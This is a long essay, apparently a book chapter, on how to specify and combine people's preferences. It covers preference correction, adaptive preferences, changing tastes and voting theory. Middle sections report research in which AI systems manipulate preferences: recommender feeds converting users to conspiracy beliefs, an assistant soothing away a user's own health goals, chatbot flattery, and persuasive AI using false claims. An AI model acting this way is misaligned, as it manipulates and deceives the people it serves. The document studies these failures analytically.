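Economists who accept that people make mistakes often try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They think it assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychological quirks distort what the inner agent tries to do.

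In their example, a cafeteria customer takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They give him the powers of "SuperReasoner", who feels what the customer feels but has all the relevant information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner may still find the cake more appealing when it is at the front. He has made no mistake about cake, fruit or logic, so removing the customer's errors doesn't reveal whether he really prefers cake or fruit.

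AI researchers face a similar difficulty when they build models that infer what people want from their flawed choices. They can include a list of known biases, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, that list depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered.

The objection is strong against calculating a purified preference on someone's behalf, but it doesn't apply to the man who opposed reactors. He heard the facts and revised his own view, so nobody needed to imagine a more rational person inside him.

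### Whether corrected wants would agree

Yudkowsky's procedure acts only where people's corrected wishes agree. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the aim as overlaying all the reflective equilibria that humans might reach and seeing what has the most coherent support. A person is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and her judgments about particular cases no longer conflict.

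There are some reasons to expect agreement. Better evidence could settle some disputes, such as one over euthanasia between people who disagree only about its effects on society. And over the last few centuries, many countries have abandoned slavery and come to value democracy so much that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic.

Forethought thinks the historical trend towards liberal values is weak evidence. These values may have spread because countries that held them happened to industrialise first or win wars, because such values suit industrial economies, or because trade rewards conformity. None of these causes would make people agree in a very different future. People with modern values would also naturally think history has been moving in the right direction.

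According to Forethought, even people who agree on a moral theory could want very different things. Two classical utilitarians, who care only about the total amount of happiness, could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it and what kind of brain or computer produces it best. They could also reflect differently: one may trust her intuitions about cases while the other prefers simple principles, and one may be willing to move much further from her starting views. If morality depends on people's attitudes, there is no obvious reason they would make the same choices. If it doesn't, they are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but may not act on them. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that long reflection would lead him to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

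This argument mainly concerns agreement on the best possible future, and a ministry needs much less agreement than that. The two utilitarians can disagree about the ideal brain and still both want children to survive malaria. But someone specifying what people want shouldn't assume that correcting preferences enough will remove the need to combine conflicting ones.

### Wishes about one's own wishes

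Fred's wish to stop hating people is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. It seems right to trust it over his wish to kill Steve. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, however, the meta-preference needs correcting. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but he grew up believing this is theft, and he wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn Jim in. A procedure that made Huck more like the person he wished to be, without first examining what he had learned, would lead him to turn Jim in.

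So a specifier can't treat a meta-preference as better informed just because it is about other preferences. Huck is confident in his, but much of what supports it is false. It would be better to give him the facts first, including facts about Jim, and only then ask what sort of person he wants to be. This works only if he is willing to listen. A villager may say that she doesn't want anything to change her mind about mosquitoes, because scientists always lie. Someone could check whether they do, but she won't accept the results.

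A nun who avoids arguments against her vows is different, because she may know that such arguments exist and still prefer to keep her promise. A specifier who treats her refusal as ignorance replaces her respect for loyalty with his own respect for open-mindedness. Likewise, some people who would reject the advice of their more reflective selves may be right about what they care about.

Yudkowsky argues that human helpers shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. This is because people are too bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He doesn't apply the same rule to a powerful machine, because he thinks a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him.

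If people's extrapolated wishes were against using Yudkowsky's procedure, the system would shut down or replace itself with something they did want. But the decision would rest with the people they would become, so a villager's objection today might not count if her improved self would agree. Yudkowsky also admits that programmers must choose the first definition of what someone "would want", and that different starting definitions may lead to different results, each acceptable by its own standard. A ministry has no machine that can predict what its villagers' ideal selves would want, so it should follow the rule for human helpers.

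### Wants cut down to fit

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and asked why we should judge whether a society is just by how well it satisfies people's wants, if people stop wanting what they can't have. By that measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm if he doesn't want them.

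Elster distinguished the fox, who changes his mind without choosing to, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as a Stoic might. He also distinguished the fox's change of mind from learning. Someone who moves from the countryside to a city and comes to prefer the city has learned something if she keeps that preference when she could easily move back. If she would prefer the countryside again as soon as she returned, she has probably just adapted to wherever she was.

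Amartya Sen worried that satisfaction could hide severe deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Allocating medical care according to these answers would have favoured the widowers over the widows.

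In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Then they began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concludes that governments should guarantee people certain basic capabilities whether or not they ask for them. Her conclusion relies on a list of objective goods.

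Serene Khader thinks outsiders are often too quick to decide that deprived women have absorbed a low opinion of themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that many are making sensible trade-offs among bad options. Suppose a woman gives her husband and sons most of the food. She may believe that she deserves less, or she may value her own health but know that she would lose her home if her husband left. In the second case, Brandt's procedure wouldn't change her choice, because she already has the facts. If a health worker persuades her to insist on an equal share, she may end up worse off. She needs money of her own, or somewhere else to live.

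Khader still thinks outsiders have reason to suspect a preference that conflicts with basic flourishing and that someone formed in poor conditions, and to work out with the person what is wrong and what would help. The same applies to villagers who call malaria an ordinary part of life and ask for nothing. Some may have stopped hoping for a cure, while others may have learned that asking the ministry is a waste of time.

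### Telling correction from replacement

Asking a person afterwards whether she is glad of the change is an obvious test, but an unreliable one. The villager who learns that a bite can't alter her children's genes will probably say yes, though she may say so out of politeness. A recruit to a sect is often glad too, and C. S. Lewis's conditioners would have made sure that everyone approved of their work. Someone may also resent losing a comforting belief even though it was false.

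Several other tests don't depend on approval after the event, though a specifier can pass each of them without having corrected anything.

| Test | What counts as passing | How to pass it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Her own reasons | The correction removes a false belief that she gave as her reason | Check the beliefs of opponents only |
| Rival presenters | She reaches the same view whoever explains the facts | Choose rivals who leave out the same fact |
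| Changed order | She reaches the same view whichever facts come first | Test people who have stopped listening |
| Wider options | She gives up the preference when she gets a real alternative | Make other help depend on taking the alternative |
| Advance consent | She asked for this kind of help beforehand | Offer "information" and deliver persuasion |
| Willingness to lose | The specifier also accepts corrections that go against him | Accept them only on minor points |

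Suppose 40 per cent of villagers support the release at first. The ministry divides them at random into two groups, and has supporters explain the facts to one and opponents explain them to the other. If support rises to 62 per cent in one group and 58 per cent in the other, the facts probably caused most of the change. If it rises to 70 per cent in one and falls to 25 per cent in the other, the ministry has mostly measured the speakers' influence.

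The ministry should also keep the original answers and reasons beside the corrected ones. If its biologists turn out to be wrong about the mosquitoes, it can then find out which villagers it persuaded to give up correct answers.

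## Preferences that change, and that technology can change

A woman who approves a gene drive release today may live with the result for fifty years and may change her mind in that time. The release itself could be the cause. If she hasn't seen a case of malaria for twenty years, she may worry more about the engineered insects than about the disease. So the ministry needs to know how long a record of her preferences will stay accurate, and what to do when it no longer is.

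### How much people change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for treating tastes as fixed and much the same in everyone. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. They wanted economists to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, in incomes, or in what people know and can do.

In one of their examples, someone who listens to a lot of music learns to hear more in it. An hour of listening then gives her more appreciation than it used to, so she seeks more of that appreciation. On this account, she wanted musical appreciation all along, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for it. With heroin, past use makes each dose yield less euphoria, so a user who wants as much euphoria as before has to take more.

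If Stigler and Becker were right, someone specifying what people want could find out their underlying wants once and never ask again. But they make wants stable by describing them very abstractly. A person may want "euphoria" all their life while their desire for each thing a ministry could provide keeps changing. Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could directly prove that wants are stable. They recommended assuming it mainly because it makes economists look for explanations instead of saying that tastes changed.

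*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, examined whether people foresee how much they will change. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their current personalities, values and favourite things. Some also predicted how they would answer in ten years, and others reported how they would have answered ten years earlier. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30. People of all ages remembered changing more than people ten years younger expected to change. In one study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play next week.

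Quoidbach and colleagues compared some people's memories of change with other people's predictions, and memory may exaggerate change. They checked the personality results against an American survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart, and found about as much change as their own participants remembered. The forecasts could also show almost no change without anyone being under an illusion. If a woman knows that her love of travel will probably shift by two points, but not in which direction, her best single guess is that it will stay the same, and everyone else may answer the same way. The effect may also depend on culture. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a weaker one in Japan than in the United States in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2022).

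These criticisms concern how well people foresee change. They cast little doubt on the change itself, which is what would make a specification out of date.

Some wants change faster than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term urges, practical goals, long commitments such as an identity, and abstract values such as security. Urges shift with hunger or stress, while abstract values shift slowly, partly because people who grew up in safer conditions gradually replace those who didn't. Choosing something can also change how much a person likes it, mostly when she had no firm view beforehand. A villager who votes for the release without much conviction may favour it more a year later because she voted for it.

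### Which self decides

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

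Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it. The husband could reply that he is the one who will be poor, and that he has learned things about land and peasants that he didn't know at 25. I wonder how much people's sympathy with the young man depends on his politics. Suppose he had made his wife promise never to let the peasants have the land, and had later become a socialist. Few people would want her to keep that promise against his later wishes, though it has the same form.

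A village could put the ministry in the wife's position by agreeing to a release and asking the ministry to ignore any later change of heart, on the grounds that people forget how bad malaria was. If the ministry agrees, it will be enforcing an old preference against the people who have to live with the result. If it refuses, the village cannot protect a considered decision from a passing panic.

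The Russian knows what he might become, but some choices have results that people can't imagine beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that having a first child teaches people what it is like to love that child, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and may also change what they care about most. In her invented example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand, but they now judge by what vampires want.

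Paul concludes that people can't make such choices by imagining how good each outcome would be for them and weighing it by its probability. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life and preferences will be like. One reply is that the usual method doesn't need imagination. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and 70 per cent of parents like her rate parenthood at 9 out of 10 while the rest rate it at 2. She can calculate an expected rating of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 without knowing what being a parent feels like. This deals with her ignorance, but the ratings reflect the preferences of people who are already parents. She still needs a reason to go by the preferences she would acquire instead of the ones she has.

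Richard Pettigrew proposes using both in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, gives each a weight, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose a villager is choosing between running the family farm (option X) and training as a nurse in the capital (option Y). We can leave out her past selves to keep the calculation simple.

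| | Worth to her present self | Worth to the later self it produces |
|---|---|---|
| X: the farm | 8 | 4 |
| Y: nursing | 5 | 9 |

If *w* is her present self's share of the weight, X wins when

8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to 8*w* > 5, so she should stay only if her present self gets more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. With equal weights she should go, by 7 to 6.

The sum works only if all these selves score on the same scale. She might just use bigger numbers after becoming a nurse, so that the nurse's 9 means what she now means by 4.5. X would then win with any weight over about 14 per cent. This is the same problem as comparing the farmer's 100 with the teacher's 100, except that here the scores all belong to one person.

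Pettigrew leaves people much freedom over the weights, which seems right when they are choosing for themselves. A ministry can't claim the same freedom when it chooses for other people. It could ask the villager to set the weights, but then her present self would decide how much her other selves count.

### Technologies that act on wanting

Farms and careers change people slowly and as a side effect, but some technologies change what people want more directly. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B, a 59-year-old who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild, and he began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

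Music had never mattered much to him, though for decades he had liked Dutch songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio. From then on he listened almost only to Cash, bought all his CDs and DVDs, and never got tired of them. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

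This case involves only one patient. Mantione and colleagues think that the current may have changed his taste directly, or that it may have made him calmer and more confident and he then found music that matched his mood. Either explanation is awkward for Stigler and Becker. On their account, years of listening should have given Mr B a lasting ability to enjoy Johnny Cash, but he enjoyed the music only while the stimulator's battery was working. They could count electricity as something that helps produce musical appreciation, but then almost any change inside someone's head would count as a change in circumstances rather than in taste.

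Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, may affect a want that does much more harm, the craving for alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Craving fell significantly more in the semaglutide group. People in that group also drank less on the days they drank, but the number of those days was about the same, and their average alcohol consumption over all days didn't fall significantly more than the placebo group's.

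Later trials also gave mixed results. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) covers a Danish trial of 108 people with obesity seeking treatment for their drinking. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with a placebo, so the drug accounts for about 15 points of the improvement. Nobody followed the patients after treatment ended, according to Outlook Business' *A Weight-Loss Shot for Alcohol Addiction?*, so it isn't clear whether the change lasts. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another trial that did not achieve its main goal. Heavy drinking days fell there too, but the drug did not eliminate craving in laboratory tests.

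It is also unclear whether the drug changes what people want. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether the drug acts on the brain's reward system, works through weight loss or makes drinking unpleasant. If the drug removes a man's craving for alcohol, it has changed what he wants. If it makes alcohol sicken him, he may like the idea of being drunk as much as ever but avoid drinking because of the nausea, just as he might if the price went up.

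People can welcome such a change or merely undergo it. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to drink less. Their participants agreed to take the drug, but that doesn't show they wished to want alcohol less. The Danish patients had come for help, so many of them presumably hoped for a weaker craving.

Unlike an injection, persuasion gives people something to think about. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic, and the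 AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. When the researchers made an AI system write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies, and most such opinions are instrumental, so their results don't establish that AI systems can now change what people want. Someone who comes to support a new tax because she hears that it will pay for hospitals may still care about the same things as before. Other results fit the explanation that people changed their beliefs about policies rather than their goals. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the unrestricted AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

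Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour, by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. If the conversations had made people care more about distant children for their own sake, one would expect some of the effect to last.

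An opinion can still change for the worse while a person's goals stay the same. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a claim was false. One could test what had changed by telling people afterwards which claims were false. If a woman's support for the tax drops back to where it was, the conversation changed only her beliefs. If it stays up, she may have found other reasons or come to care about something new.

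### Satisfying wants by changing them

Anyone who can change what people want can easily satisfy those wants. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and you will always have a supply, so you will meet it at once. The injections give no pleasure. Over 40 years you would have about 14,600 very strong desires and fulfil them all.

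Parfit imagines being offered an addictive drug, with ample supplies, that gives you a strong desire each morning for another injection. If a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, you should accept, but hardly anyone would. Parfit's remedy is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole. This handles the drug he describes, because most people don't want a life organised around injections, but it wouldn't handle a drug that also made them want such a life.

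Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem in AI systems that learn to please people over time. In their example, Bob doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores every later one at 100. Suppose the feed can show him one a day, and a day without any scores 0. If it shows him one every day, his total is 0 after two days and 2,800 after 30. A system built to maximise the sum of Bob's reactions, each judged by what he wants at the time, will therefore make him a believer.

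Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case, in which a person can have only two sets of preferences and can't change back. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises the total score will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, if changing someone's preferences lowers the total by 500 points at first and then adds one point a day, the system will change them if it plans two years ahead, but not if it plans only one.

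Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A system that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, even though clickbait loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

This can happen without anyone intending it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which recommendations change what people do, and what people do changes what they like. The company making the recommendations then treats the new behaviour as evidence of what people wanted. If it surveys its users, it may find them satisfied because the recommendations have already changed them, much as C. S. Lewis's conditioners would have found the people they conditioned satisfied.

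### Rules for permissible influence

Few people would object to all influence on preferences. Teachers and therapists change what people want, and people often thank them for it. Three common standards for telling acceptable influence from manipulation are prior consent, later endorsement, and what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system whose actions can change people's preferences, and some correspond fairly closely to these standards, under slightly different names.

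Requiring prior consent gives authority to the preferences a person starts with. Mr B signed a consent form to have his disorder treated, but nobody could have warned him that the treatment would give him a new liking for Johnny Cash's music. A rule that required detailed consent to every change would exclude most of education.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences tends to lock those preferences in. If Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it converts him again. Such a system can also change people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his original self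 would have approved.

Later endorsement has the opposite fault, since anyone who can change a person's mind can obtain it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant aims to maximize her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about health makes her happier than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely glad. The Alice who made the request would have been horrified, but this rule gives her view no weight. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots flatter people for a similar reason, because developers train them on judgments people make after reading the answers.

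A specifier could instead ask how someone's wants would have developed without the technology, and judge by those. This allows wants to change as people grow up. But some people's wants would not have improved on their own. For a man who would have craved alcohol all his life, the rule judges his treatment by the wants of someone who still craves it. It also fails to protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so that ambition still counts in favour of pushing him. A stricter version forbids the system to alter the natural course of anyone's preferences at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is then the system's only permitted option.

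Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that the system could lead a person to have. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But preferences that a person never comes to have can also block an action. Suppose a tutor could make a girl love mathematics by teaching it well, or despise it by teaching it badly. If she would prefer no lessons to good ones once she despised it, the rule forbids good lessons.

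One could avoid all these conflicts by declaring one set of preferences correct, such as the ones a person would have if fully informed. But somebody would have to choose that set, and serving those preferences could still lead the person to reject them, as it does with Derek.

The examples are tiny, and they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. However, better data wouldn't remove the difficulty, because Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system already knows what everyone wants and how those wants would change. They also point out that the same scores can describe good or bad influence. Every number in the conspiracy theory example could stay the same if the example were instead about a boy who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them.

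Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed, which is a reason to judge the method of influence as well as its result. People may accept learning and deliberate self-improvement but reject subliminal messages, even if they would end up wanting the same thing. A boy who comes to love the piano by practising has no complaint, but he would have one if his parents had drugged his milk to make him love it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences.

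A brain stimulator and an injection both bypass a person's reasoning, but a patient who has failed to reason himself out of a compulsion may want them for that reason. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems addressed people's reasoning throughout, but their false claims were about as persuasive as their true ones. A rule based on the method of influence would need to consider whether what people hear is accurate as well as whether they have a chance to think about it.

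### Governing how wants develop

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these standards. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within five limits.

- **Coherence.** The system may not set her urges, goals, commitments and values too much at odds with each other.
- **Endorsement.** At the end of the period, she must not strongly regret how things went.
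- **Influence.** Her preferences may not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Accuracy.** The factual beliefs behind her preferences may not become less accurate.
- **Options.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must protect her ability to choose later.

A system that gets around one limit may break another. Alice is glad about what her assistant did, but if it eased her worries by playing down the risks of fast food, it made her beliefs less accurate. A feed that contains nothing false could still fail on coherence if it keeps a student scrolling when she means to be asleep.

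The limit on influence doesn't work well as Kanwal and Tran write it. At each step, they measure the distance Δ between a person's expected preferences and the baseline. They then require the sum of these distances to stay within a budget *B*:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B*

Because the changes are summed over time, a lasting change counts again at every step. Suppose a drug weakens a man's liking for alcohol by 2 points and someone measures the change weekly. If the effect wears off after five weeks, it uses 10 units of the budget. If it lasts two years, it uses 208. A budget of 100 would therefore allow the drug only if it stopped working within 50 weeks.

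Expected preferences can hide some changes completely. If a feed is as likely to push a moderate user far to the left as equally far to the right, her expected position stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. Designers could correct both faults by counting only new movement and comparing the full range of results instead of the average.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that comparing people with how they would be if left alone is not enough when their existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Semaglutide would use up a lot of a drinker's budget if the baseline were no treatment, but very little if it were good medical care, which might include a similar drug. Whoever picks the baseline largely decides whether the treatment is allowed. Kanwal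 and Tran leave that choice open, along with the size of every limit.

Their list is still more useful than any single rule, because a designer can see from it what to look for. They are also right to demand more of systems with more influence, since nobody needs to monitor a train timetable's effect on its readers' values. But they acknowledge that somebody must decide which changes count as improvements.

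If a change can be reversed, the person undergoing it can help make that decision. A doctor could ask a man on semaglutide whether he wants to continue, then pause the injections and, if the craving comes back, ask him again. If he says yes both times, it doesn't matter which self has authority. If he wants the drug only while he is taking it, the doctor is in much the same position as the Russian's wife and has to decide which self to listen to.

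## Combining many people's preferences

Even if every villager gave an informed and settled ranking, the ministry would still have to combine thousands of rankings into one decision. When people disagree, different sensible rules for combining the same rankings can produce very different decisions.

A dispute about a single number shows this more clearly than the mosquito example. Aircraft could cool the planet by releasing particles into the stratosphere that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption lowered the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

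Suppose that, of the people whose preferences count, 45 per cent want no cooling, 30 per cent want 0.5 degrees of cooling, and 25 per cent want 3 degrees. Everyone likes a level less the further it is from their favourite.

| Rule | Cooling, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Anyone may cool, and nobody can reverse it | 3 |
| More cooling needs a three-quarters majority | 0 |
| The level with the most first choices wins | 0 |
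| The level that beats every other in a majority vote wins | 0.5 |
| Choose the smallest total of squared distances from what people want | 0.9 |
| The same, counting the third bloc's losses double | 1.32 |

### The free driver

The first row describes what happens if countries agree on no rule. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) contrasts this with the free-rider problem in cutting emissions. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country would like the others to do it, and together they do too little. Cooling the planet may cost only about $8 billion a year on one rough estimate, so a single medium-sized economy could afford to do too much.

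The outcome depends on whether other countries can undo the cooling. If they could do so easily, the first bloc would warm the planet again whenever the third bloc cooled it, and the model would have no settled result. Weitzman assumes they can't, because he thinks counteracting the particles would be difficult. Whoever wants the most cooling then sets the level for everybody, so the third bloc gets its 3 degrees and the other 75 per cent of people get far more cooling than they want.

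The model leaves out a lot. A country that sprayed particles despite its neighbours' objections might face sanctions or war, and would need to keep its aircraft flying for years. But the model shows that without a rule, the outcome can be the one furthest from what most people want.

### Why one-dimensional disputes have a majority winner

The economist Duncan Black showed in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948) that majority voting works well when people disagree along a single line and each has one favourite point on it. If everyone is lined up by how much cooling they want, the person in the middle belongs to the second bloc and wants 0.5 degrees. That level beats any lower one with the votes of the second and third blocs (55 per cent), and any higher one with at least the votes of the first and second (75 per cent).

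The middle person's choice also has the smallest total distance from everyone's favourites. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 would bring 25 of every 100 people a tenth of a degree closer to their favourite and take the other 75 a tenth further away. The average, 0.9, is better only if losses grow faster than distance, so that being 3 degrees from one's favourite is nine times as bad as being 1 degree away, rather than three times.

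Weitzman adjusts the voting rule for people who think too much cooling is worse than too little. Suppose each degree too much does λ units of harm and each degree too little does 1 − λ. He proves that countries reach the least harmful level if an increase needs a share λ of the votes and a decrease needs 1 − λ. Black's result is the case where λ is one half. Weitzman proposes three quarters, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. At that threshold there would be no cooling in the example, because only 55 per cent of people want any.

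His proof requires λ to be the same for everyone, and he says he has no strong basis for assuming this. The third bloc, for example, might well think that a missing degree is worse than an extra one. The harms in his proof also depend only on the level of cooling, not on how fast it changes. If the programme had kept the planet 3 degrees cooler for decades, his rule would let a quarter of the voters end it at once. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) points out that stopping abruptly would cause a sharp rebound in warming.

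### Cycles

In a real dispute about cooling, countries could disagree about where to release the particles as well as how much to cool. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power* that cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall, and that the effects depend on where and for how long people release the particles.

Suppose three countries, with one vote each, are considering three plans. All the rankings are invented.

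| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1, which fears for its rain | No cooling | Cool the north | Cool the tropics |
| Country 2, which is losing its ice | Cool the north | Cool the tropics | No cooling |
| Country 3, which is too hot | Cool the tropics | No cooling | Cool the north |

Countries 1 and 3 prefer no cooling to cooling the north. Countries 1 and 2 prefer cooling the north to cooling the tropics. Countries 2 and 3 prefer cooling the tropics to no cooling. Each country's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the villager with intransitive preferences.

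Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the countries first vote between no cooling and the north, no cooling wins but then loses to the tropics. Each starting pair leads to a different winner, because the plan that enters last always wins.

Adrian Van Deemen's *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014) gathered 37 studies covering 265 real elections. The studies found cycles in 25 of them, or about 9 per cent, mostly in small bodies such as parliaments. So cycles are uncommon but still common enough to matter, especially since a few delegates, rather than billions of voters, would probably decide on cooling.

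### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting rule does not fully solve this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule can meet five modest-looking conditions at once when there are at least three options and a finite number of people.

1. The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. It produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
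3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The usual proof looks at groups that can decide a question whatever anyone else thinks. The third condition implies that everybody together is such a group. The first four conditions imply that a group with this power over one pair of options has it over every pair, and that any such group of two or more people contains a smaller group that also has it. Repeating that last step eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

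Majority voting breaks the second condition when it produces a cycle, and choosing the level with the most first choices breaks the fourth. In the cooling example, zero wins with 45 per cent of first choices. But if 3 degrees comes off the ballot, its supporters move to 0.5, which then beats zero by 55 to 45. The group's preference between zero and 0.5 has reversed, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two levels.

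Arrow's theorem shows something narrower than that there is no such thing as what a group wants, though some people read it that way. If preferences lie along a line, as in Black's example, majority voting with an odd number of voters satisfies the other four conditions. Discussion may sometimes bring rankings closer to that pattern. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a specifier who also knows how strongly people feel can use that information too.

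### Voting strategically

A rule also has to work when people misreport what they want. In the first-choice vote, the third bloc can do better by claiming to want 0.5 degrees most. That level then wins with 55 per cent, and the bloc gets 0.5 instead of nothing.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem is general, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their result applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may submit any ranking, then either one person always decides the winner or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

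This problem, too, can be avoided when the options lie on a single line. With the majority winner, the third bloc gains nothing by claiming to want 30 degrees instead of 3, because the same person is still in the middle. If it claims to want less than 0.5, it can only push the result further from 3. Weitzman's supermajority rule has the same protection.

An average does not have this protection. If a specifier took the average of what people say they want, and everyone else answered honestly, the third bloc could get exactly 3 degrees by asking for 11.4. The second bloc, which finds 0.9 too high, would also have a reason to ask for 0 degrees. So a rule that uses more information about what people want can also give them more reason to lie about it.

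### Adding people up

John Harsanyi proposed a very different approach in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem uses a scale based on choices between gambles, and it has three main conditions.

- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The group's ranking of gambles does the same.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

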